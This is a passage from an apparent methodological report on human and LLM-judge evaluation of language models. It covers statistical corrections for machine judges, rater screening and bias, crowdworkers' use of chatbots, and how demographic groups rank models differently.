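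*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) analyses another approach, prediction-powered inference, in detail. Suppose a machine judges 10,000 items and prefers the model on 58% of them. People and the machine both judge 200 other items. People prefer the model on 51% of these and the machine on 57%, so the machine seems to overestimate the win rate by six points. Subtracting this from 58% gives a corrected estimate of 52%.

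The same calculation can start from the human result:

estimate = human win rate + weight × (machine win rate on the 10,000 items − machine win rate on the 200 items)

With a weight of 1, this is 51 + (58 − 57), again 52%. The machine's results suggest that the 200 items were slightly unfavourable to the model, so the estimate moves up. If the machine predicts human verdicts poorly, the evaluator should use a smaller weight, and a weight of zero leaves the human result unchanged. In theory, adding machine judgments with the best weight never makes the estimate less precise, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate that weight too.

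### How much can this save?

The saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between machine and human judgments. With an unlimited supply of machine judgments, each human judgment is worth up to 1 / (1 − ρ²) human judgments used alone. At a correlation of 0.6, that is 1 / (1 − 0.36), or about 1.56, so 200 human judgments are worth about 312. With 10,000 machine judgments, the same 200 are worth about 309.

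Evaluators often report agreement rather than correlation. If both the machine and the raters prefer each model about half the time, the correlation is twice the agreement rate, minus 1.

| Agreement between machine and human verdicts | Correlation | Value of 200 human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 208 |
| 68% | 0.36 | 230 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 312 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 556 |

With 68% agreement, GPT-5.2 would therefore save little in a close comparison. A correlation of 0.6 requires 80% agreement, well above the rates the preference studies found.

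Disagreement between people also limits how much a machine judge can save. If two raters give the same verdict with probability A, then in a close comparison even the best possible machine judge makes each human judgment as informative as at most 1 / (2 − 2A) human judgments without it. When raters agree 66% of the time, that is about 1.47, so 200 human judgments can be as informative as at most about 294. At 71%, the rate among GDPval's experts, the limit for 200 judgments is about 345.

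The money saved depends mainly on who the human raters are. An extra 112 judgments would cost about £250 from ordinary raters at £2.25 each, but $5,600 from experts at $50 each. At 1.4 cents each, 10,000 machine judgments cost $140, plus the cost of generating the answers. Combining human and machine judgments therefore saves far more on expert work. But expert tasks are also expensive to write, which limits how many a machine can judge. If people judged 200 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks and a machine judged all of them, a correlation of 0.6 between their judgments would make the result about as precise as one from 288 human judgments alone.

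Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers most want help evaluating their newest models, which are often better than any available judge.

Their argument is easiest to see with questions that have right answers. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 questions correctly and uses its own answers to mark other models. If some better models get the same 84 right and some of the others too, the judge marks each extra correct answer as a mistake, so the best of them gets the lowest score.

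The proof assumes that the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model wins. It therefore does not directly cover close contests, where the model wins about half the time and any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. Dorner and colleagues' experiments suggest that savings are small even so. On MT-Bench, adding GPT-4 as a judge helped less than doubling the number of human judgments would have, for all six models. Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when the judge is much stronger than the models it evaluates.

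They also explain why high agreement with human raters isn't enough. If people prefer a model 90% of the time, a judge that always picks that model will agree with them on 90% of items. Its verdicts contain no information about which items the model loses, so they don't reduce the number of human judgments needed.

More recent methods still need human votes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested ways to correct a machine judge's errors on Chatbot Arena votes, using only 10% of the human labels. That left about 49 votes for comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even if a machine judge made those votes as informative as twice as many, the win rate would still have a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 percentage points.

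In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to leaderboards that choose which models to compare as votes come in. Their method gives extra weight to votes on rarely chosen pairs, so that frequently chosen pairs don't dominate the ranking, and sets a separate weight for the machine judge on each pair. It cut costs by up to 53% in tests on artificial data, partly by favouring cheaper comparisons. They also prove that, with an imperfect judge, the results are reliable only if the leaderboard keeps sampling some human comparisons at random.

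### Copying the raters' bias

All these corrections treat the human judgments as the truth. Gao and colleagues explicitly assume that their human evaluator represents the average expert. If the rater pool is skewed, the correction moves the machine's result towards the skewed human result.

In the earlier example, a pool of raters with too many programmers gave a win rate of 57.5% when the true figure was 47.5%. If a machine judge correctly estimated 47.5%, it would appear to be ten points too low on the items that people also judged. The correction would add those ten points, raising the estimate to the incorrect 57.5%.

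Training a judge on human preferences causes the same problem. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when verdicts are categorical, the ideal judge under their test always gives the panel's majority verdict. A judge that shares most users' tastes can therefore fail the test if the panel has different tastes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judging with Confidence* that a judge trained on single verdicts also erases minority views. They instead train judges to predict what share of people would prefer each answer, so a judge can report that opinion is split 60 to 40. Their method can fit any distribution of preferences, including a skewed one. If programmers supply 90% of the training labels, the judge will learn to predict the preferences of a population that is 90% programmers.

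## Who ends up in the rater pool, and how well do they judge?

Using human verdicts to correct a machine judge helps only if the raters judge well and share the tastes of the model's users. The paid pools that developers have described in detail were small groups of contractors the developers chose themselves. High agreement within such a pool is weak evidence of quality, because the raters may make the same mistakes or the developer may have selected them for similar tastes.

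### Three paid pools

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers, to train and evaluate InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and Ouyang and colleagues compared the results with their own judgements. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7. Candidates needed roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and a score of about 6 to pass. The researchers wanted people who could recognise text that would offend different groups, but they couldn't legally hire by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which groups they felt able to judge for.

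Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans made up 17%. The researchers wrote that the group was "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models. They kept it small so they could stay in close contact with everyone.

The same contractors produced training data for InstructGPT and judged its outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had called this practice "perilous", because a model can learn to exploit its raters' quirks. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a separate group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but they came from the same two suppliers, so their preference may still reflect tastes that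 the suppliers' workers share.

Anthropic chose its early raters differently, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains. It invited experienced US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with its models and pick the better of two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The pool was therefore equivalent to at most about 31 equally busy raters, no matter how many others supplied the rest.

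Anthropic kept the workers who wrote varied, sophisticated conversations, on the theory that they would also be better judges. It largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, and they often preferred answers with broken web links.

For Command A, Cohere used "specially trained human annotators", according to the caption of its main results chart. They judged accuracy, style and how well answers followed instructions, with business use in mind. The description omits where the raters live, what work they have done and which answers they were trained to prefer. A customer would need to know all three to decide whether the 65 or so raters resemble its own staff.

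### What screening for agreement does

According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training from human feedback, developers commonly screen raters by how often they agree with one another and with experts. This can remove careless people, but also people with different tastes.

Suppose each item pairs a long answer from one model with a short answer from another. Half of the users prefer long answers, half prefer short ones, and each user picks the length they prefer on 85% of items. Among all users, each model wins 50% of the time, and two randomly chosen users agree on only half the items.

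Now suppose the researchers always choose the short answer and hire only people who agree with them on at least 75% of the items in a long test. Nearly everyone they hire will like short answers. Agreement between raters rises to about 75%, so the pool looks much more reliable. But the win rate of the model with long answers falls from 50% to 15%, which is badly wrong for the users as a whole. Real tests mix many kinds of items, so they rarely select for one taste this strongly.

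Training raters can have the same effect. *BeaverTails* (2023), a collection of safety judgments, used 70 full-time raters, who at first disagreed with the researchers about questions such as how an assistant should discuss gun control or marijuana legalisation. The researchers revised their criteria and discussed the raters' questions almost daily. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%, and the researchers required at least 90% before accepting work. Clearer criteria probably prevented some real mistakes, but on gun control the raters may simply have learned what the researchers wanted.

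OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened group 77.3%. These figures give no sign that screening raised agreement, but they don't show that it lowered agreement either, because the two groups may have judged different items.

Raters from a broad pool can also agree reasonably well. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, using workers from Karya, a data company that recruits in every Indian state and focuses on rural and marginalised communities. Three people judged each pair of answers on a smartphone. Their Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) was 0.54. Some of the models were much better than others, which made agreement easier.

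### Crowdworkers and experts on the same texts

Two 2021 studies cast doubt on how well crowdworkers judge machine-written text. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators judge translations that crowdworkers had also scored, and the two groups ranked the translation systems very differently. For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues had three experts and five crowdworkers score the same 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated.

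Narayanan (2026) re-examined the SummEval scores in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*. Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers had not answered at random. But they were not agreeing about which of the 16 systems wrote better summaries. The choice of system explained about 1% of the variation in their scores, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores.

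This was not apparent from their agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.41 among the experts in their first round. An evaluator choosing the group with higher agreement would have chosen the crowdworkers. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in a second round, when they could see one another's first scores.

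The choice of group also determined how good a machine judge looked. Narayanan tested a 32-billion-parameter judge whose scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.43 to 0.61, but with the crowd's at only 0.03 to 0.07. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) similarly reports that, on consistency, a machine judge had an alpha of 0.65 with experts, while the crowd's median score had one of −0.35.

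This doesn't prove that the experts were right. The crowdworkers had no second round, which may explain part of the gap, but Narayanan could not identify the cause. The gap is also much smaller on some tasks. When Jha compared crowdworkers with screened experts on chatbot answers, the choice of pool changed win rates by less than three points.

Narayanan notes that few data sets allow this kind of check, because it needs separate ratings of the same items from two identifiable groups. Recent evaluations of specialist work instead show how well experts agree with one another or with machines. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, and machine judges then repeated the task. The machine judges generally picked the same best model as the specialists but ranked the rest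 differently. GPT-5.5 noticeably favoured its own answers, and its Kendall's tau with the specialists was −0.2, slightly worse than chance.

Experts can disagree nearly as often as chance would predict. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and two experts reached the same verdict 58% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.16. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts checked whether answers met specific criteria, and their kappa was 0.59. Narrower questions probably make agreement easier, though the two studies also used different material.

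### Attention and pay

If a fraction r of judgments are random clicks, the winning model's margin over 50% shrinks by that fraction, and the number of judgments needed to detect it grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − r)². With 10% random clicks, a true win rate of 55% looks like 54.5%, and detecting it takes about 1,300 judgments instead of 1,050. More judgments can make up for random clicks, but not for a shortcut such as always choosing the longer answer, because that favours one model.

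Payment per task rewards speed. Anthropic found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour rather than by the task, but MTurk workers produced data much faster. The evidence on fatigue is indirect. About a third of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey found the work repetitive, although most respondents enjoyed it.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on MTurk and Prolific, requiring an approval rate above 98% on both. On MTurk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of those MTurk participants may have been working together, and an evaluator could wrongly treat dozens of judgments from such a group as independent. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological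 Science, reports that MTurk has become less popular with researchers as other platforms have offered better quality controls.

Attention checks catch only some bad work. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of other participants. Chatbots answer that question easily, so the researchers think these people pasted in chatbot text for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. But in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, participants who had apparently outsourced their answers scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than honest ones, so a check that removes only low scorers would keep them.

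### Raters who ask a chatbot

If a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better, the evaluator records a machine's judgment as a human's and may never know. Concern about this began with a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used language models when asked to summarise text. Workers are more tempted to use a chatbot for summarising than for picking one of two answers.

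Later studies looked for AI use in several ways. Xu and Malkin checked for copying and pasting and asked participants directly. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared the length of each answer with the number of keys the participant pressed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a search, led by a Prolific employee, for surveys completed by a program. The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), who matched 408 Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories with records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026 in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*.

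| Source | Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | 50 people on Prolific, 2025 | Suspected chatbot use in one survey | 8% of people |
| Xu and Malkin | 49 people on MTurk, 2025 | Suspected chatbot use in one survey | 83.7% of people |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* | 928 people on Prolific, 2025 | Text the participant could not have typed | About 9% of people |
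| Retraction Watch | About 4,800 responses from 12 companies | Probably completed by a program | Under 1% of responses |
| Retraction Watch | 400 responses from MTurk | Probably completed by a program | About 16% of responses |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 408 ChatGPT users on Prolific | ChatGPT help with any part of a submission | 1% of submissions |

The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. In Sehgal and colleagues' sample, 68% of workers had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once, but few did so often. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third admitted using language models for some of their survey work. Both figures count people rather than submissions, so the share of submissions written with a chatbot's help could still be small.

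The 1% figure could be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories and about three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. Prolific paid for the study that Retraction Watch describes and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't test.

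Chatbot use would barely affect a win rate if it replaced only 1% of human judgments. If a chatbot's verdicts would give a model a win rate 20 points higher than people's verdicts, replacing 1% of judgments would raise the win rate by 0.2 points, and replacing 80% would raise it by 16. Heavy users matter more in a small pool, and Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. If one of 20 equally busy raters used the chatbot for every judgment, the win rate in this example would rise by one point. The risk of bias is greater if the chatbot is one of the models being compared, since a model may favour its own answers, as GPT-5.5 did in the clinical study.

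Chatbot use is especially hard to detect in preference judgments because a choice between A and B leaves no text to examine. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but the detector described in Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* works only on free-text questions. Tab-switching isn't a reliable sign either, and raters may need to leave the page to check facts. The risk of losing payment also does little to deter raters, since researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions explicitly banned AI and the records showed a payment decision.

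*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four had noticed chatbot use, and most of them had expected it. Common precautions were warnings and attention checks. Warnings may work on some platforms. Xu and Malkin detected no chatbot use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use chatbots, though the rate without the request was only 8%. On MTurk, they disabled copying and pasting instead. Suspected chatbot use fell, but 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation.

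All these measurements come from survey and crowd platforms, so they are weak evidence about the contractors whom AI developers train and employ for months.

### Error or taste?

Raters disagree partly because some make errors, such as missing a false statement or clicking without reading. Skill, time and clear instructions reduce errors, but careful people still differ in taste. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) asked 102 people on Prolific to compare models' advice on personal dilemmas. In one dilemma, a girl learns that her younger brother is being bullied, but he begs her not to tell their parents. One rater may prefer advice that protects the brother and another may prefer advice that keeps his trust, and neither is making an error that training could correct.

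An evaluator can start to separate error from taste by giving raters some items twice. If raters have the same opinions and differ only through random slips, they should contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other. If they instead repeat their own verdicts 85% of the time but agree with one another only 72% of the time, the 13-point gap reflects lasting differences between people. The repeats should be far apart so that raters don't just remember their first answer. Watts and colleagues repeated 10% of their comparisons with the two answers in reverse order, which also exposes anyone who always picks the same side.

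Test questions can catch careless raters without penalising unusual tastes if the questions have clear answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of how people label interview quotations, used four test questions on which earlier raters had agreed very strongly. Anyone who fails several such questions is probably careless or confused. OpenAI's screening test was riskier because it measured agreement with researchers on customers' ordinary prompts, so a candidate could lose marks for a legitimate preference.

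A consistent difference between raters' preferences can still come from a mistake. Raters who never click on links will consistently prefer some answers with broken links, and hiring more people with the same habit won't correct the error. The evaluator can separate mistakes from differences in taste by telling these raters that the link is broken and asking them to judge again. Those who change their verdict had missed the problem, while those who still prefer the answer, perhaps because it explains the subject more clearly, have different tastes.

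Discussion can also help, but its results are harder to interpret. Stiennon and colleagues agreed on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. They may have pointed out one another's mistakes, or some may have deferred to colleagues. Asking people to exchange reasons and then vote again in private would reduce the pressure to conform.

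They also found that taking the majority verdict of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater had disagreed with the researchers independently, and with the same probability on every item, the majority would have agreed with them about 81% of the time. The raters therefore probably disagreed with the researchers on some of the same items, either because those items were hard for everyone or because the raters' tastes differed from the researchers'.

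An evaluator can retrain or remove raters who make errors. But removing raters for their tastes changes whose preferences the win rate measures, so the evaluator should keep them and report how raters' opinions differ.

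## Does the winning model change with the raters' age, country or politics?

Suppose people under 35 prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and older people prefer it 42% of the time. If 80% of the raters are under 35, A's expected win rate is 56.4% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 42). But if only 40% of users are under 35, A would win just 49.2% of comparisons among users, so the raters would favor the model that suits users slightly less, even if every rater judged carefully.

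The size of the error follows from two differences:

error = (group's share of the raters − its share of the target population) × (group's win rate − everyone else's win rate)

Here that is (80% − 40%) × 18 points, or 7.2 points, however many raters take part.

A skewed pool of raters changes the winner only if the groups prefer different models. In the example, A wins whenever more than about 44% of the people judging are under 35. If older people instead preferred A 52% of the time, A would win with any mix of ages, and too many young raters would only exaggerate its lead.

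Studies of real raters have found differences between groups, most clearly for age. These differences are usually small compared with those between individuals in the same group, and chance could explain many of them.

### Rankings by region

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains 8,011 conversations, collected in late 2023, between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would influence the ratings less.

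To rank the models, they treated each pair of ratings as a contest. A model's score is the share of time a person would spend on it if they kept moving from one model to another, usually towards the one that wins more of the contests between the two.

The ranking of models changed with the participants' location. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among people in the United States, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. The ranking also changed with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B did very well on controversial topics but not in free conversation, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

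Some of this movement is probably luck, because the regional samples were small. Britain and the United States had quotas of at least 300 people each, which left at most 900 for the rest of the world. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores were fairly even across the top ten models, so a panel of that size couldn't reliably identify the best one. Those draws ignored region, but a regional sample of similar size would be just as noisy.

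The researchers then tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the US sample, which roughly matched the census, and picked the model that this panel rated highest on average. They looked at how the whole US sample had rated that model and how often people had chosen it over the others on screen. They repeated this many times, and did the same for Britain.

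Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the US results, panels of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than panels of 100 people drawn from the full sample. Panels of 100 White people seemed to make better choices for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but their choices were worse for non-White people, a difference that would not show up in the overall average.

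PRISM's models are now about three years old, and few people still need to choose between PaLM 2 and Llama 7B, but its result about sampling still applies. When several models are close in quality, a sample of ten raters will often pick a different winner than a sample of a hundred, and a hundred raters from one group may pick a model that suits another group poorly.

Kirk and colleagues also found that no model was the favourite of most Americans. The most popular one came first 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, well above the 25% expected of a model of average appeal. If its three opponents were equally strong and the Bradley–Terry model held, a model with 45% of first choices would beat each of them about 71% of the time. It could therefore win every head-to-head evaluation even though many users preferred a different model.

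### Age, ethnicity and politics

In HUMAINE, the largest study of demographic differences in win rates, Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models. They recruited from 22 groups: three age brackets and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in Britain. Participants chose their own topic and sent at least three messages, each of which went to both models being compared. The researchers estimated each model's overall strength and an adjustment for every group, and weighted the results to match census data.

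A model's rank within a group of raters differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places when raters were grouped by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity.

Mistral's Magistral Medium shows the effect of age most clearly. In the United States, it ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher with the older group than with the younger one, and came first among older people in both countries. It also ranked first overall, so an American developer whose users were mostly young would have picked a different model from the overall winner.

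The share of ties for overall winner also rose with age, from 9.7% in the youngest bracket to 12.5% in the oldest. HUMAINE can't show much about whether groups prefer different models on trust, ethics and safety, because 65% of those verdicts were ties. In a group with 2,200 comparisons, only about 770 would have a winner on trust, or 55 for each model.

All three authors work for Prolific, which supplies raters and would benefit if developers decided they needed carefully balanced samples. The data are public, so this is no reason to dismiss the results, but the strength of the authors' claims deserves scrutiny. The paper argues that a single overall ranking is insufficient, whereas the project's earlier announcement, *HUMAINE* (2025), said the demographic differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. The announcement also reported more disagreement between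 ethnic groups than between political ones, while the paper reports the reverse.

### How much of the shift is chance?

A model's rank in one group would differ from its overall rank even if every group had the same tastes, because each group supplies only part of the data. Each HUMAINE group contributed 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model. A win rate based on 160 judgments has a standard error of about four percentage points.

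This sampling error moves models more places in the ranking when their true win rates are closer together. If their true win rates against the whole field had a standard deviation of 10 points, sampling error alone would move a model by between two and three places on average. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would move a model by about two.

By this rough calculation, chance alone could produce shifts as large as those for politics and ethnicity. The comparison isn't exact, because Petrova and colleagues used a statistical method that pulls uncertain group results towards the average, which removes some noise. Assigning participants to random groups of the same sizes and measuring the average shift again would test this directly.

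The age effect is probably real, even if noise accounts for part of the 2.8 places. Groups of similar size should have similar amounts of noise, yet the shift for age was about twice as large as for the other two characteristics. Magistral is a hand-picked example, and some of the 616 ranks (28 models in 22 groups) could look striking by chance. But it ranked lower with older people in both countries, which is less likely to be luck.

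Ranks can also make small differences look large. Below the top two models in HUMAINE, several had closely overlapping ranges, and many of the lower-ranked ones were statistically indistinguishable. A tiny change in score can move a model in such a cluster down five places.

Estimates for combinations of characteristics are even less certain. Petrova and colleagues checked whether the share of ties in each combination differed from the share expected from its two characteristics separately. The largest difference, 8.5 percentage points, was for politics and ethnicity in Britain. But some of those groups were very small. There were only 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK, so a tie rate of 10% in that group would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

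The same problem affects comparisons between languages. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped Chatbot Arena votes by the language of the prompt. For each pair of models, they calculated how often two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their size, would prefer different models. For the five most divided pairs, the groups would disagree 42% to 47% of the time.

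These percentages rest on very few votes. In the most divided pair, most voters preferred Claude Opus 4 on English prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash on Chinese, Polish and Russian prompts. There were 54 votes on English prompts and 32 on the others, including just five on Chinese prompts. The 47% follows from those counts (2 × 54/86 × 32/86) and would be the same whether the majorities in each language were narrow or overwhelming. If two models were equally good, the majority in English would still differ from the majorities in all three other languages about one time in eight. Khalaf and colleagues had 253 pairs to search, so they could expect to find some like this by chance.

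Showing that two groups differ in their preferences takes far more data than finding which model wins overall. If one model's win rate against another differs by five points between two groups, an evaluator needs about 2,100 judgments from each group to detect the difference with 90% power. The total of about 4,200 is four times the number needed to detect a 55% win rate. HUMAINE had about 2,100 comparisons per group, but they were spread over 378 possible pairs of models.

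### Safety and offensiveness

Groups may differ more over what is harmful or offensive than over which answer is more helpful. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After the researchers removed careless raters, 104 remained, from five racial or ethnic groups and three age groups. People in India and the United States rated a second set of 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

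Every rater in the smaller set judged every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from seeing different material. Aroyo and colleagues found a great deal of disagreement, but concluded that some demographic characteristics influence safety judgments more than others. Latino raters agreed with one another most by a standard reliability score, but White raters did by two other measures.

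The 36,400 ratings came from only 104 people, including 25 White, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. With so few people, the ratings are much better evidence about these individuals than about the groups they came from.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) had more raters but fewer ratings from each. Its 4,309 raters came from 21 countries in eight world regions. Each rated how offensive they found 40 of the 4,554 social media comments, and at least three people in every region rated each comment.

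People from the same region agreed only slightly more than people from different regions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within a region and from 0.09 to 0.11 with people elsewhere. The figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose many comments that had divided earlier raters. Still, knowing a rater's region did little to help predict how they would rate a comment.

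Grouping people by their moral values sometimes revealed more agreement than grouping them by region. Davani and colleagues used a questionnaire about values such as equality, loyalty and respect for authority to sort participants into six clusters. Agreement was 0.18 within the most united cluster, higher than in any region, and 0.07 within the least united, whose members agreed slightly more with outsiders than with one another.

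Regions differed most over comments that mentioned religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. The standard deviation of the regions' majority verdicts was 0.47 for these comments, compared with 0.41 for comments chosen because they were generally divisive. This result also calls for caution, because a majority among three people can easily be due to chance. If "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, verdicts decided by eight coin tosses would have a standard deviation of about 0.46 on average.

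Both studies asked people to judge texts one at a time, so they don't show how often one model would beat another. But they suggest that an evaluation of safety or sensitive topics needs many raters from each group, because a few people can't represent a whole country.

### The same prompts in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an ordinary win-rate evaluation. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips, and chose among four answers to each. All four came from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to express different values. Professional translators prepared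 versions in the local languages.

The default answer's popularity varied widely between countries. The last column below gives its win rate, calculated from its share of first choices with the Bradley–Terry model, assuming the other three answers were equally popular.

| Country | Chose the default answer | Implied win rate against each alternative |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 82% |
| Italy | 53% | 77% |
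| France | 51% | 76% |
| Brazil | 45% | 71% |
| India | 35% | 62% |

An all-American pool of raters would greatly overestimate how much people in India like the default answer, but it would probably still pick the right winner, since the default comes out ahead in all five countries. In a closer contest with the same differences between countries, raters in the United States and India could easily have picked different winners.

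National differences almost disappeared when Zhang and colleagues set the default answer aside and looked at which values people preferred. They used two scales from research on world values. One runs from religion, family and authority to reason and individual choice. The other runs from economic and physical security to self-expression and tolerance. People within each country varied widely on both scales, but the overall pattern was much the same in all five countries.

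This is surprising, because the same two scales separate countries well in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey with questions about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. The researchers suggest that everyday, non-political prompts don't bring out those differences. Two countries that differ in opinion surveys may therefore still prefer the same chatbots.

The study also suggests that ordinary evaluations may hide differences in taste. When Zhang and colleagues gave the prompts to 21 models in English, nearly all the answers leaned towards individual choice and self-expression. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary answers from one model included any that leaned traditional. If both answers to a prompt express the same values, raters who disagree about values can't show it by choosing between them, so they will look more alike than they are.

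Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised that share to 60%. The researchers used this method to build *Community Alignment*, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how people disagree about the same prompt.

### Weak predictors of individual taste

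Several studies have found that demographic labels do little to predict how a particular person will judge a text. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict individual people's ratings. The models did reasonably well when they could learn from a person's past ratings, and adding demographic details did not improve their predictions further. The demographic patterns they had learned also did not help them predict the ratings of new people.

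*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) offers less direct evidence for the same conclusion. It found that the strongest predictor by far of whether a language model agreed with a human rater was how divided people were about the text, ahead of the rater's gender, race or education. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) cites a similar result from Hu and Collier, who found that telling a model about a person's background improved its predictions slightly, mainly for texts on which people disagreed.

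This is good evidence against treating one young woman or one Indian engineer as representative of a group. It is weaker evidence that the mix of raters doesn't matter, because a characteristic that barely predicts individual ratings can still change the average.

In the opening example, age explains only about 3% of the variation in individual judgments when 40% of people are under 35. Someone guessing each person's choice would be right 50.8% of the time without knowing their age and 58.8% of the time knowing it. Even so, having too many young raters raised A's win rate by seven points and changed the winner.

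A developer who wants to personalise answers should learn from each user's own choices, since demographic labels add little. These prediction studies didn't set out to measure whether groups differ on average, which a developer needs to know when using one overall win rate.

### Different people, different questions

In PRISM and HUMAINE, people chose their own topics, so groups may rank models differently because they asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues give an example: suppose men ask more about aliens, and GPT-4 is poor on that subject. GPT-4 would then rank lower among men, even if men and women liked the same answers.

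Topics varied between groups in their data. Older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants in any other region. Of the links the researchers tested between topics and personal characteristics, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

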